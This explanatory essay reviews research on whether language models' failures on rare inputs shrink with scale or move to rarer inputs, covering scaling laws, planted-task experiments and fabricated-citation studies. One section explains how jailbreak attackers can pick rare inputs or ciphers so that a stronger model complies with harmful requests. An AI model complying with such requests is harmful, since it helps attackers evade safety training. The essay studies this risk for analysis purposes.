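# Do language models' failures on rare inputs shrink with scale, or move to rarer inputs?

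## What a long-tail failure is, and three ways the tail could change

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They make far more mistakes on some subjects than on others. A current model will seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong. Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is much less famous. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to give a date only if it knew it. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

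Far more web pages give Einstein's birthday than Kalai's. If you sort all facts by how many pages mention them and plot the counts, the line starts high with a few widely covered facts, drops steeply, then runs low and nearly flat through a huge number of facts that hardly any pages mention. That low stretch is the long tail. A long-tail failure is an error on a kind of input that is rare in training data or in use, such as a question about an obscure person, a request in a language with little text online, or an oddly worded request.

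Larger models make fewer mistakes overall, but it is less clear what happens to the mistakes in the tail. Those could become less frequent, or move to even rarer inputs and to tasks that only newer models can attempt.

Settling this requires a way to measure rarity. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer. If the question is where Dante was born, those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then tested BLOOM, a family of open models in several sizes. The largest answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when 10,000 were.

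The document count is rough, because in a hand check of 300 questions, only about 60% of the documents contained anything useful. Still, rarity seems to cause the errors. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a model from scratch, accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many documents. Rare questions are not simply harder, since people given the right Wikipedia text did best on the rarest ones.

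Document counts also miss some kinds of rarity. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) surveyed the research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. They sort it by language, culture, specialist field and time, and point out that a fact few web pages mention may be basic to contract law or materials science.

### Parameters, data, scaling laws and Zipf's law

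A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The largest open models have trillions. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports on its Kimi blog that its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion. Developers measure training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token, and after each batch of text an algorithm changes the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. Computation is the arithmetic that training requires, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

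"Scale" can mean parameters, training data or computation, and a claim about scale is hard to check until it is clear which one changed.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or accuracy from these quantities. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, use a common form:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the loss that no model can remove. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to training runs. More text shrinks only the last term, so a small model's loss could not fall below L₀ + A/N^α even with unlimited text, while a large enough model gets below that with a finite amount. Huang and colleagues infer that larger models learn some part of the data that smaller ones never would under the same training. In their experiments, that part consisted of rare and complex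 tasks, because common tasks take up a small model's capacity first. They treat the formula as motivation for those experiments, not as proof, since a curve that fits at ordinary sizes need not hold with infinite data.

The formula describes an average over all text, so it doesn't show which inputs improved. To work that out, you also need to know how unequal the frequencies are, which Zipf's law roughly describes. In English text, the most common word appears about twice as often as the second most common and about three times as often as the third. More generally, the item at rank k has a frequency proportional to 1/k^s, where the exponent s sets how fast the frequencies drop. A few items are therefore common and very many are rare.

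### What to measure

Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- The fixed-input error rate is the error rate on one unchanged set of rare inputs, compared across models.
- The aggregate error rate is the error rate over all inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs.
- The tail boundary is the level of rarity at which a given model succeeds half the time.

The BLOOM results give a rough estimate of the tail boundary. For the largest model (176 billion parameters), it lies somewhere between ten and 10,000 relevant documents. The smallest model (560 million parameters) has no boundary within the tested range. Even on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, its accuracy was less than a quarter of the largest model's, so it failed more than half the time.

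An aggregate error rate can be low even when a model fails on every input in one rare group. Badhe and colleagues give an example from medical imaging, where high overall accuracy can hide a consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer. Averages also hide sudden changes. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. The average loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, but each puzzle had a rough network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded.

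### Three readings

If the tail shrinks with scale, larger models have lower error rates on the same rare inputs. Researchers can test this by giving one list of rare questions to models of increasing size. If error rates stay level or rise, that counts against a shrinking tail, at least for inputs as rare as those on the list.

Under the moving-boundary reading, the tail boundary shifts to rarer inputs as models scale, while inputs well beyond it still fail as often as before. Testing this requires measuring failure rates at several levels of rarity. It would be evidence for the reading if the half-success point moved to rarer inputs while the failure rate on the rarest inputs stayed the same. It would be evidence against it if the boundary did not move, or if performance on the rarest inputs improved as much as performance on the rest.

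Then there is the possibility of a new tail, meaning that greater capability itself creates failures. These would occur on inputs that weaker models handled safely, could not process, or were never given. Suppose someone writes a harmful request in a cipher. A model that cannot read the cipher cannot comply, while a stronger model that can read it might. (Badhe and colleagues use "New Tail" for something else, namely events after a model's training data ends.)

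One way to test for a new tail is to give a weaker and a stronger model the same inputs. Inputs on which only the stronger model does harm would be evidence of a new tail. If the stronger model failed only where the weaker one also failed, that would count against it. This comparison doesn't help with tasks that nobody would have given the weaker model. For those, researchers have to look at what people now ask models to do and how often the models fail.

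A shrinking tail and a moving boundary can both be true of the same models. As the boundary moves toward rarer inputs, it can pass through a fixed list of questions, and errors on that list then fall. The two readings differ only on inputs further out, which the list may not contain, so falling errors on one list do not rule out a moving boundary. Errors that stay level do not rule it out either, since the questions on the list may be so rare that the boundary has not reached them yet.

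### A worked example

Suppose that people ask a model about items whose frequencies fall as rank to the power 1.25, and that the list of items never ends. The model handles the K commonest items and fails on all the rest. This is a simple case of the theory that Michaud and colleagues propose, in which networks pick up separate pieces of knowledge or skill in order of how often each is useful. The aggregate error rate is the combined frequency of everything past rank K:

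error(K) ≈ K^(−0.25) / (0.25 × 4.6) ≈ 0.87 × K^(−0.25)

The 4.6 is the sum of 1/k^1.25 over all ranks. Dividing by it makes the frequencies add up to one.

| Items handled (K) | How often the rarest of them comes up | Aggregate error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | once in 145 million requests | 2.75% |
| 10 million | once in 2.6 billion requests | 1.55% |
| 100 million | once in 46 billion requests | 0.87% |

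When a model goes from handling the one million most common items to handling the ten million most common, its total errors fall by 44%. The entire reduction comes from the nine million added items. The model still fails on every item past rank ten million, so errors on those items stay at 1.55% of requests.

Accurate tests could give different results depending on which items they contain. A random sample of ordinary requests would show errors falling from 2.75% to 1.55%. A test drawn only from the nine million newly covered items would show errors falling from 100% to zero. A test of items past rank ten million would show 100% both times, and the tester might well conclude that scale doesn't reduce failures on rare inputs. A random sample of a few thousand ordinary requests would also be very unlikely to include any particular item near the boundary, which is a problem when a single failure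 could be serious.

Halving the aggregate error rate takes 16 times as many items, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many.

The drop in errors also depends on whether the extra scale is parameters or text. If each item takes up a fixed number of parameters, as Michaud and colleagues assume, a model with ten times the parameters can learn ten times as many items. If a model has to see an item some minimum number of times, ten times the text lets it learn items that are ten times rarer. Those items are only about 6.3 times further down the ranking, so errors fall by 37%, compared with 44% for ten times the parameters.

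The exponent of 1.25 is close to two measurements. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found 1.23 for the frequencies of about 65,000 scholarly concepts. Michaud and colleagues grouped a small language model's predictions by the skill each seemed to need, and got about 1.24 for the sizes of the groups. Both measurements are uncertain. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of theirs at 0.2 or more, and the rate at which loss fell with size in the same family of models suggested an exponent of about 1.08. At 1.08, tenfold coverage would cut errors by only 17%. Smith and colleagues also found that the exponent varied between subjects, from about 1 in broad fields to 3 or 4 in niche topics.

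The endless list is also an assumption. If the list stopped at 100 million items, the step from one million to ten million would cut errors by 64%, and a model that handled all 100 million would make no errors. The tail could conceivably run out like this for the founding dates of universities, but that is much harder to imagine for all the ways of wording a request.

Real models' accuracy falls gradually as inputs become rarer, rather than dropping from perfect to near zero at one rank. BLOOM's accuracy declined gradually as documents became scarcer. Michaud and colleagues likewise found that most individual predictions of real language models improved over several model sizes, and only some improved all at once. The tail boundary is therefore defined by a success rate of one half, which marks the middle of the decline.

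### Model size and release date

The BLOOM models range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters and all use the same collection of training text. If the larger models make fewer errors on the same questions, the likely reason is their extra parameters and the extra computation those parameters require.

A comparison by release date has no such control. Kimi K3 is newer than Kimi K2, but it also differs in architecture, data and training methods, and the Kimi blog credits these changes with making it about 2.5 times as efficient at turning computation into performance. The next release, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, according to its download page. *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as K3 with much more computation spent on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. A chart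 of errors by release date would not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on factual questions that ranged from famous to very obscure. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. Among models of the same size, each additional month in release date was associated with a change of 0.13 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning tests, by contrast, earlier research that Li cites found that capability per parameter doubled about every three and a half months. A new model may therefore reason much better than an old one of the same size without recalling more obscure facts.

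Comparisons within a family also have limits. A family may offer only three or four sizes, and a result from one family may not carry over exactly to another. Smith and colleagues found that model size and topic frequency explained 74% to 94% of the variation in recall within single families, but only 60% across four families combined.

A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total parameter count and its active parameter count, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K3, for example, divides much of its network into 896 blocks, called experts, and activates 16 of them at a time.

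### When someone is looking for failures

The aggregate error rate weights each input by how often people send it, so it is a fair guide to how often ordinary users will see errors. Those weights no longer apply when an attacker picks the inputs. The usual attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

In the worked example, an attacker who sent ordinary requests at random would need an average of about 36 tries to hit a failure when the model handles one million items, and about 65 when it handles ten million, which is some protection but not much. An attacker who knows that rare inputs tend to fail would skip the common ones and choose an input past the boundary, succeeding on the first try in either case. Testers who choose questions because models get them wrong are doing something similar, so their error rates are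 weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use.

For attacks, the effort needed to find a failure matters more than how often the input would come up in ordinary use. Rarity can still increase that effort, since an attacker has to think of the unusual wording or have a program search for it. But the search only has to succeed once, because after someone posts a working jailbreak online, anyone can copy it and the input is no longer rare.

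## Rare tasks planted in training data

The effect of rarity is hard to isolate in ordinary text. A fact that few pages mention may also be hard to learn for other reasons, and a skill such as addition takes too many forms for anyone to count exactly how often it appears. Huang and colleagues therefore invented two tasks, planted them in ordinary training text at frequencies they chose, and trained language models of five sizes on the mixture. They also built a much simpler artificial system in which they could calculate what a network of each size should learn.

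### What more text can and cannot teach

Huang and colleagues use the scaling law given earlier, which has separate terms for parameters and text, to divide a larger model's advantage into two parts. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one 2.4, when each is trained on the amount of text that makes the best use of its computation. If unlimited text would lower the small model's loss to 2.6, then more text could close 0.4 of the 0.6 gap, but closing the other 0.2 would take more parameters.

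More training text will fix a small model's failures on rare inputs if they belong to the 0.4, because the model is then undertrained, but no amount of training will fix them if they belong to the 0.2.

### Earlier theories of learning order

Theorists had already proposed that models learn common things first. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) studied about the simplest possible learner, which memorizes every example, answers correctly on items it has seen, and fails on all others. If an item has frequency θ, the chance that it is still unseen after n examples is (1 − θ)^n. The expected error rate is therefore the sum of θ(1 − θ)^n over all items.

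| How often the item comes up | Chance of failure after 1 million examples | Chance of failure after 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million | 37% | 0.005% |
| Once in 10 million | 90% | 37% |
| Once in 100 million | 99% | 90% |
| Once in 1 billion | 99.9% | 99% |

Hutter studied a system simple enough to calculate by hand and showed that, after training on n examples, most of the remaining errors come from items with a frequency near 1/n. Ten times as much data therefore shifts the whole pattern of errors to items that are ten times rarer, which is a moving boundary with scale measured in training data. If the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the error rate follows a scaling law and falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). If there are only finitely many items, all equally common, errors instead fall exponentially with n.

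Hutter's learner has unlimited memory and cannot generalize. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, used in the worked example above, adds a limit on memory. It divides knowledge into separate pieces called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not.

Michaud and colleagues considered the all-or-nothing assumption their riskiest. A later paper, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), derives the power law in their model from the structure of the data, but suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. The quantization model also treats the quanta as independent, although some skills presumably build on others. It assumes that a well-trained network ends up with the most useful quanta, but doesn't explain how training achieves this.

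### A network with room for N features

Huang and colleagues' artificial system has 32 tasks. In each, the network receives 1,024 random numbers and has to compute certain weighted combinations of them, called features. All the tasks share one layer, which can hold only N numbers at a time, where N is the network's width.

A feature's importance is how much it affects a task's answers, and its utility is that importance multiplied by the task's frequency. Huang and colleagues proved that overall error is lowest when a model keeps the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to, and drops the rest.

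Take two tasks, one making up 92% of the examples and the other 8%. In both, the first feature has an importance of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on, so that the jth feature has an importance of 1/j². Each extra unit of width then adds one feature:

| Width | Feature added | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, 1st | 0.92 |
| 2 | Common task, 2nd | 0.23 |
| 3 | Common task, 3rd | 0.102 |
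| 4 | Rare task, 1st | 0.08 |
| 5 | Common task, 4th | 0.058 |
| 6 | Common task, 5th | 0.037 |
| 7 | Common task, 6th | 0.026 |
| 8 | Rare task, 2nd | 0.02 |

At width 3, the network has learned nothing about the rare task. At width 4, its error on that task drops to 39% of the starting level, assuming an infinite list of features. The error stays there until width 8, where it drops to 24%. The width-3 network would learn three of the rare task's features if it trained on that task alone. When it trains on both tasks, it uses all its space for the common task's features because they reduce the total error more.

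Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths on their 32 tasks, and the errors closely matched these predictions. In one setting the wider networks learned a task that made up only 0.25% of the examples. When the tasks differed in complexity, utility still predicted the order in which the networks learned them, but frequency alone no longer did.

They then trained six of the networks for a million steps, ten times the usual length. The error on tasks that did not fit stayed close to what a network would get by always guessing the average. So in this system, more training doesn't help networks learn the tasks beyond the boundary.

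### Forgetting between rare examples

Utility determines what a network should end up with, but it doesn't explain how a network learns something it hardly ever sees. During training, each batch of examples produces a gradient, which is the change to the parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that batch. Gradients from different tasks interfere when they push the same parameters in different directions. In a narrow network, this leads to a cycle:

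1. A batch with rare examples moves the shared parameters slightly toward a rare feature.
2. The next batches contain only common examples. The network has not finished learning the common tasks, so these batches move the same parameters back.
3. When the next rare examples arrive, almost nothing is left of the first change, and learning starts over.

Huang and colleagues calculated the rate of forgetting for a single neuron shared by two tasks. After G steps on the common task, about e^(−2ηG) of the change from the rare task remains, where η is the size of each training step. With η at 0.001, about 88% would remain after 64 steps, but only 8% after 1,280.

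A wider network gets out of the cycle because it can finish learning the common tasks. Huang and colleagues proved that the size of the common tasks' combined gradient is at most 2√(λδ), where λ is the highest utility of any common feature and δ measures how much of the common tasks the network still gets wrong. If δ falls by a factor of 100, this limit falls by a factor of 10, so common examples disturb the other parameters much less.

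A rare feature lasts only if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature competing for the same space. In the two-task example, a network of width 3 might briefly learn the rare task's first feature, which has a utility of 0.08, but the common task's third feature, at 0.102, will eventually replace it. At width 4, the rare feature stays because its utility is higher than that of the common task's fourth feature, which is 0.058.

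Huang and colleagues tested whether forgetting matters separately from frequency by varying the spacing of a rare task's examples while keeping their overall frequency fixed. They withheld the task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch. At a frequency of about 0.06%, that batch held roughly 20 examples after 64 steps or 390 after 1,280.

Longer gaps reduced what networks of every width learned about the rare task, so overall frequency wasn't all that mattered. The reduction was much larger in narrow networks, which learned the task briefly after each batch and then lost it, while wide networks retained enough to improve with later batches. Performance on the common tasks hardly changed. Bunching the examples also meant that fewer training steps included any, which may account for some of the reduction but doesn't obviously explain why it was so much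 larger in narrow networks.

### The planted tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues based their language models on the design of OLMo, a family of open models. The five sizes are labeled from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, but the full counts run from 7 million to 4.7 billion. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text in about 50,000 batches.

The planted tasks use 100 randomly chosen tokens, each assigned a number from 0 to 99. The numbers never appear in the planted examples. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that means "true" if the first token's number is smaller than the second's and "false" if it isn't. One example reads "address analyze pony", where "pony" means true. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or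 more.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. Half went into the training text and the other half were kept for testing, so a model that had only memorized its training pairs would do no better than chance on the test pairs.

The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run contains about 5,000 examples, enough to show each training pair about once.

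Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones. The effect of size depended on the frequency. When Huang and colleagues plotted loss on the planted task against loss on ordinary text, models of every size followed roughly the same curve at ten to a hundred comparison examples per batch. Larger models got further along that curve with the same amount of text.

At one example per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another, each at a different loss, while larger ones kept improving. Larger models also did better at this frequency for the same amount of computation, so their advantage did not come only from the extra computation they use on each token.

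The loss levelled off during 210 billion tokens of training, which suggests that more text would not fix this failure, but the loss could still fall later. On modular addition, networks sometimes memorize the training pairs first and only much later start to get new pairs right, which researchers call grokking. Among the OLMo models, only the larger ones grokked, and only when the task was common enough.

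The test pairs show that the successful models had learned a rule, and Huang and colleagues also found evidence of one inside the models. In the comparison task, a single direction in a model's internal activity encoded the order of the 100 tokens. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value from another example, the answer changed in 96% of cases as the rule predicts. They suggest that memorizing comes first and makes learning the rule possible, because a model has to retain scattered examples long enough to find what they have in common.

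The forgetting mechanism also seems to operate in these models. At the same overall frequency, spreading the examples evenly gave a lower loss than planting 100 of them every 100 batches. For the neurons most involved in comparison, Huang and colleagues measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text matched the direction that would improve the planted task, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. Ordinary text was therefore constantly disturbing the planted task in the small model, although the measurement covers only one layer and one task.

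The largest OLMo model in these experiments is far smaller than the trillion-parameter models that companies now release, and the planted examples always have the same three-token format. Huang and colleagues did not test extreme frequencies or models trained on far more text than is usual for their size. They describe the language-model results as supporting evidence, and say that greater expressive power and more efficient use of data probably also help larger models.

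### How far the boundary moves

A second planting experiment used facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer.

Accuracy rose sharply once the biographies passed a threshold share of the training text. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the text, but got about 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%. All the biographies were equally common, so the model started learning them at the same threshold. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model still scored close to zero after seeing each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times.

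Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. Training allocates a model's limited capacity to whatever reduces the loss most, and below some frequency, learning a biography reduces it less than further improvement on web text. They therefore predicted that the lowest frequency at which a model can learn biographies should fall as a power of the model's size.

To test their theory, they made some biographies much more common than others and looked for the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. That frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the predicted exponent of 1.28. A model with ten times the parameters could learn biographies about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern for real facts in several model families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency.

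This measures the tail boundary almost directly, although at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Biographies past the threshold gained almost nothing, which supports the moving-boundary reading for small models and simple facts.

Real models may not drop rare features so cleanly. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. With little superposition, their artificial networks stored the most common features and did not store the rest, much as in the 32-task system. With strong superposition, the networks stored all the features, but the overlaps caused errors. The errors fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, because a wider network has more room to spread the features apart.

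Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models. If rare knowledge works the same way, a larger model should get a little better on all inputs at once, including the rarest, and failures on rare inputs should shrink. But their evidence comes from how models represent individual tokens in the final layer, and a model could represent every token without having learned the facts in a rare biography. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a later review, notes that the measured exponent of 0.91 is close to the predicted 1, but says this doesn't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

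### More examples instead of more parameters

If utility is frequency times importance, making a task more common should work as well as making the model larger. In the two-task example, when the rare task's share doubles from 8% to 16%, it gets its second feature at width 6 instead of 8, but the common task then has four features at width 6 instead of five.

Gu and colleagues showed that a model can learn more facts from less data. Their 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies. When they deleted nearly 44% of the biographies and repeated the others more often, the model got 39.8% of all the facts right. When they deleted only 37.5%, accuracy was almost zero because each remaining biography was still too rare. A model also learned 20 times as many facts from real Wikipedia biographies when they added short summaries of the key facts.

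Evidence also comes from larger models trained on ordinary text. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as which of two countries is larger. The OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas, and mostly chose an answer by its position in the question. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the task after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens.

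A model with only 163 million parameters also learned it when comparison sentences made up 0.1% of its training text, but not when they made up 0.01%. Those sentences had exactly the same form as the test questions, which made the small model's task easier than learning the skill from ordinary prose. Chan and colleagues also could not vary the larger models' training text, so they could not show that it caused the difference there.

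The training algorithm can also help. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compares two methods of updating a model's parameters, the widely used Adam and the newer Muon. Models trained with Muon learn rare classes more evenly. Some failures that seem to come from having too few parameters may therefore come from how the model was trained.

Adding examples doesn't always work. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it would follow "Sue cried because" with "she". By step 925 it chose "she" over "he" in 94% of such tests. By step 3,500 it almost never did, although the training text had not changed. "He" is more common overall, and that pattern had displaced the rule. The same collapse occurred in the smallest of the public Pythia models but not at 410 million parameters, which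 fits the idea that larger models retain rare patterns better.

Li and Sreedhar then added sentences that supported the rule, at up to three times the density that had maintained it in a model trained on children's stories. The model did not relearn the rule. Adding the sentences before the collapse did not prevent it either. One run kept the rule while the extra sentences were included and lost it when they stopped. The added sentences used different names from the tests, so the model had to generalize from them. The experiment covered only one rule and one very small model size.

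## Scholarly references recalled from memory

Researchers chose how often each task or fact appeared in the planting experiments, but they have to estimate this frequency for facts that models learn from ordinary text. Scholarly references are convenient for this because public databases record how many papers exist on a topic and how often other papers cite each one. Researchers can also use these databases to check whether a paper named by a model exists. The first large estimates, however, used quiz questions.

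### Quiz questions and the quintillion-parameter estimate

Kandpal and colleagues took their questions from the public collections TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In their retraining test, they removed about 30% of the training text for a model with 4.8 billion parameters. This made little difference on questions that already had few relevant documents, because the original model did badly on those too.

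On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in BLOOM's parameter count raised its accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who had the relevant text in front of them. Their introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵ for "competitive" accuracy. For comparison, Kimi K3 has about 3 × 10¹² parameters.

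They did not expect more text to help much either. Five times the data usually brought small gains, and the collections of web text they compared mostly had the same common facts and the same rare ones.

Later models have done much better than BLOOM without growing nearly that large. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives results for two mixture-of-experts models before any post-training: Flash, with 284 billion total parameters, and Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Flash answers 82.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly with only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest BLOOM. It trained on 32 trillion tokens, whereas the largest models of 2022 trained on hundreds of billions. The BLOOM line comes from models trained on the same text, so it doesn't account for the effect of more training text.

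The two DeepSeek models trained on almost the same amount of text, so comparing them comes close to isolating size:

| Test of facts from memory | Flash (284 billion) | Pro (1.6 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 30.1% | 55.2% |
| FACTS Parametric | 33.9% | 62.6% |

The smaller model already answers most TriviaQA questions correctly, and the larger model does only a little better. On the two harder tests, the larger model scores 25 to 29 points higher. We would expect this pattern if failures moved to rarer inputs as models grew, although the tests may differ in ways other than rarity.

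An older DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters scored 28.3% on SimpleQA Verified, slightly below Flash, which is less than half its size. Li, who sorted facts into seven levels of obscurity, found that newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size, but this pair is an exception.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, were more pessimistic about size than Kandpal and colleagues. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a 6-billion-parameter model got 15% right, a 20-billion-parameter model 16%, and a version of GPT-3 19%. Nearly all the improvement from size was on popular questions. They concluded that scaling lets models reliably answer questions about less popular facts, but that models of practical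 size would still not be reliable on very unpopular ones. This fits the view that failures move to rarer inputs with scale, but suggests that they move slowly.

Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A model can often guess a person's country from the name, and Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on country questions hardly depended on popularity. If most of the 15% is guesswork, the scores overstate what the models knew about the rarest subjects.

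Larger models can also improve most on rare facts. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), larger models outperformed smaller ones on facts that appeared up to 128 times in training, but the gap was smaller for facts that appeared at least 1,000 times. This need not contradict PopQA, because its least popular questions may be further outside what the models know. PopQA's page views are also hard to compare with counts of how often a fact appears in training.

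### The test of 38 models

In a study published in May 2026, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics came from six subject areas, with four in each that ranged from broad to narrow. In education, these were education itself, girls' education, school dropout, and school dropout prevention in rural areas. OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly works, lists 5.9 million works on the broadest of these and 32 on the narrowest. The models returned 8,913 references in all.

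A checking service called SourceVerify searched several databases for each reference and compared it with the closest match. The title and the identifier, such as a DOI, each count for 25% of the score, the authors for 20%, and the year and the journal or publisher for 15% each. A correct field adds its weight to the score, a contradicted field subtracts its weight, and a field the model left out does not count.

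If a model gives the right title, authors and year for a real paper but names the wrong journal and gives no identifier, the correct fields add 0.60 and the journal subtracts 0.15. That leaves 0.45 out of a possible 0.75, or a score of 0.6. Another model, Kimi K2, then rated each paper's relevance to the topic. Smith and colleagues multiplied the score by 1 if the paper was relevant, by 0.5 if it was partly relevant, and by 0 if it was not relevant. They call the result "quality".

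Four people checked 288 of the references by hand. SourceVerify agreed with 94.4% of their ratings and never accepted a paper they considered fabricated. All 17 disagreements were over real papers that SourceVerify had failed to confirm. Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify, so his co-authors ran this check and left his ratings out of the figures.

### The formula

The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and come from four families: Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Smith and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

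quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. Smith and colleagues do not give the unit of P, but it must be billions. If P were the raw count, the formula would give nearly perfect recall for a model with 1 billion parameters, but the model of that size in the test scored 0.08.

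For three of the topics, the formula gives these values:

| Model size | Energy (8.6 million works) | Mobile banking (18,000 works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The idea of superposition motivated the choice of formula. Each fact has a signal that grows with its frequency and must stand out against interference from overlapping facts. Smith and colleagues say that their data are consistent with this account but do not rule out others.

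Size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and topic explains another 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. For example, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 had average scores of 0.61 and 0.45.

### Floor, ramp and ceiling

Smith and colleagues divide the curve into three parts. In the lowest, the floor, a model has so little to draw on that it fills in a template. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, used only 62 different surnames for the first authors in 236 references, and cited at least one paper by a "Smith" on every topic.

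On the ramp, quality rises steadily with both model size and the number of works. The errors here are often references to real papers with a wrong detail. In the Llama family, the share of references that SourceVerify fully verified rose from 30% at 8 billion parameters to 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%.

The curve flattens at the top because models there already get most references right. The largest closed models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.847, so the closed models had probably not reached a limit that applies to all models.

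### Where the boundary lies

The tail boundary is where the formula gives a quality of 0.5, which happens when the terms inside σ add up to zero. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the boundary is at topics with about 220,000 works. For one with 405 billion, it is at about 800. For one with 8 billion, it would be at about 240 million, far more than any topic has, so the formula predicts quality below 0.5 on every topic.

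Those figures are rough, because changing only the constant, 5.19, by one standard error would multiply or divide each of them by nearly five. Also, a quality of 0.5 can mean either that half the references are perfect and half are useless, or that all of them are partly right.

By this formula, a model with ten times the parameters reaches the same quality on topics with about 1,650 times fewer works. In the experiment with invented biographies, a model ten times larger learned facts only about 14 times rarer. The difference probably comes largely from what the two studies counted. The number of works on a topic is a poor guide to how often any one paper comes up. A narrow topic may have a few papers that everyone in the field cites, and the models chose which papers to name.

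That choice makes this an imperfect measure of the fixed-input error rate, because Smith and colleagues held the topics fixed but not the papers. A model that lists only the ten most famous papers on a topic can score well even if it can't cite the eleventh correctly.

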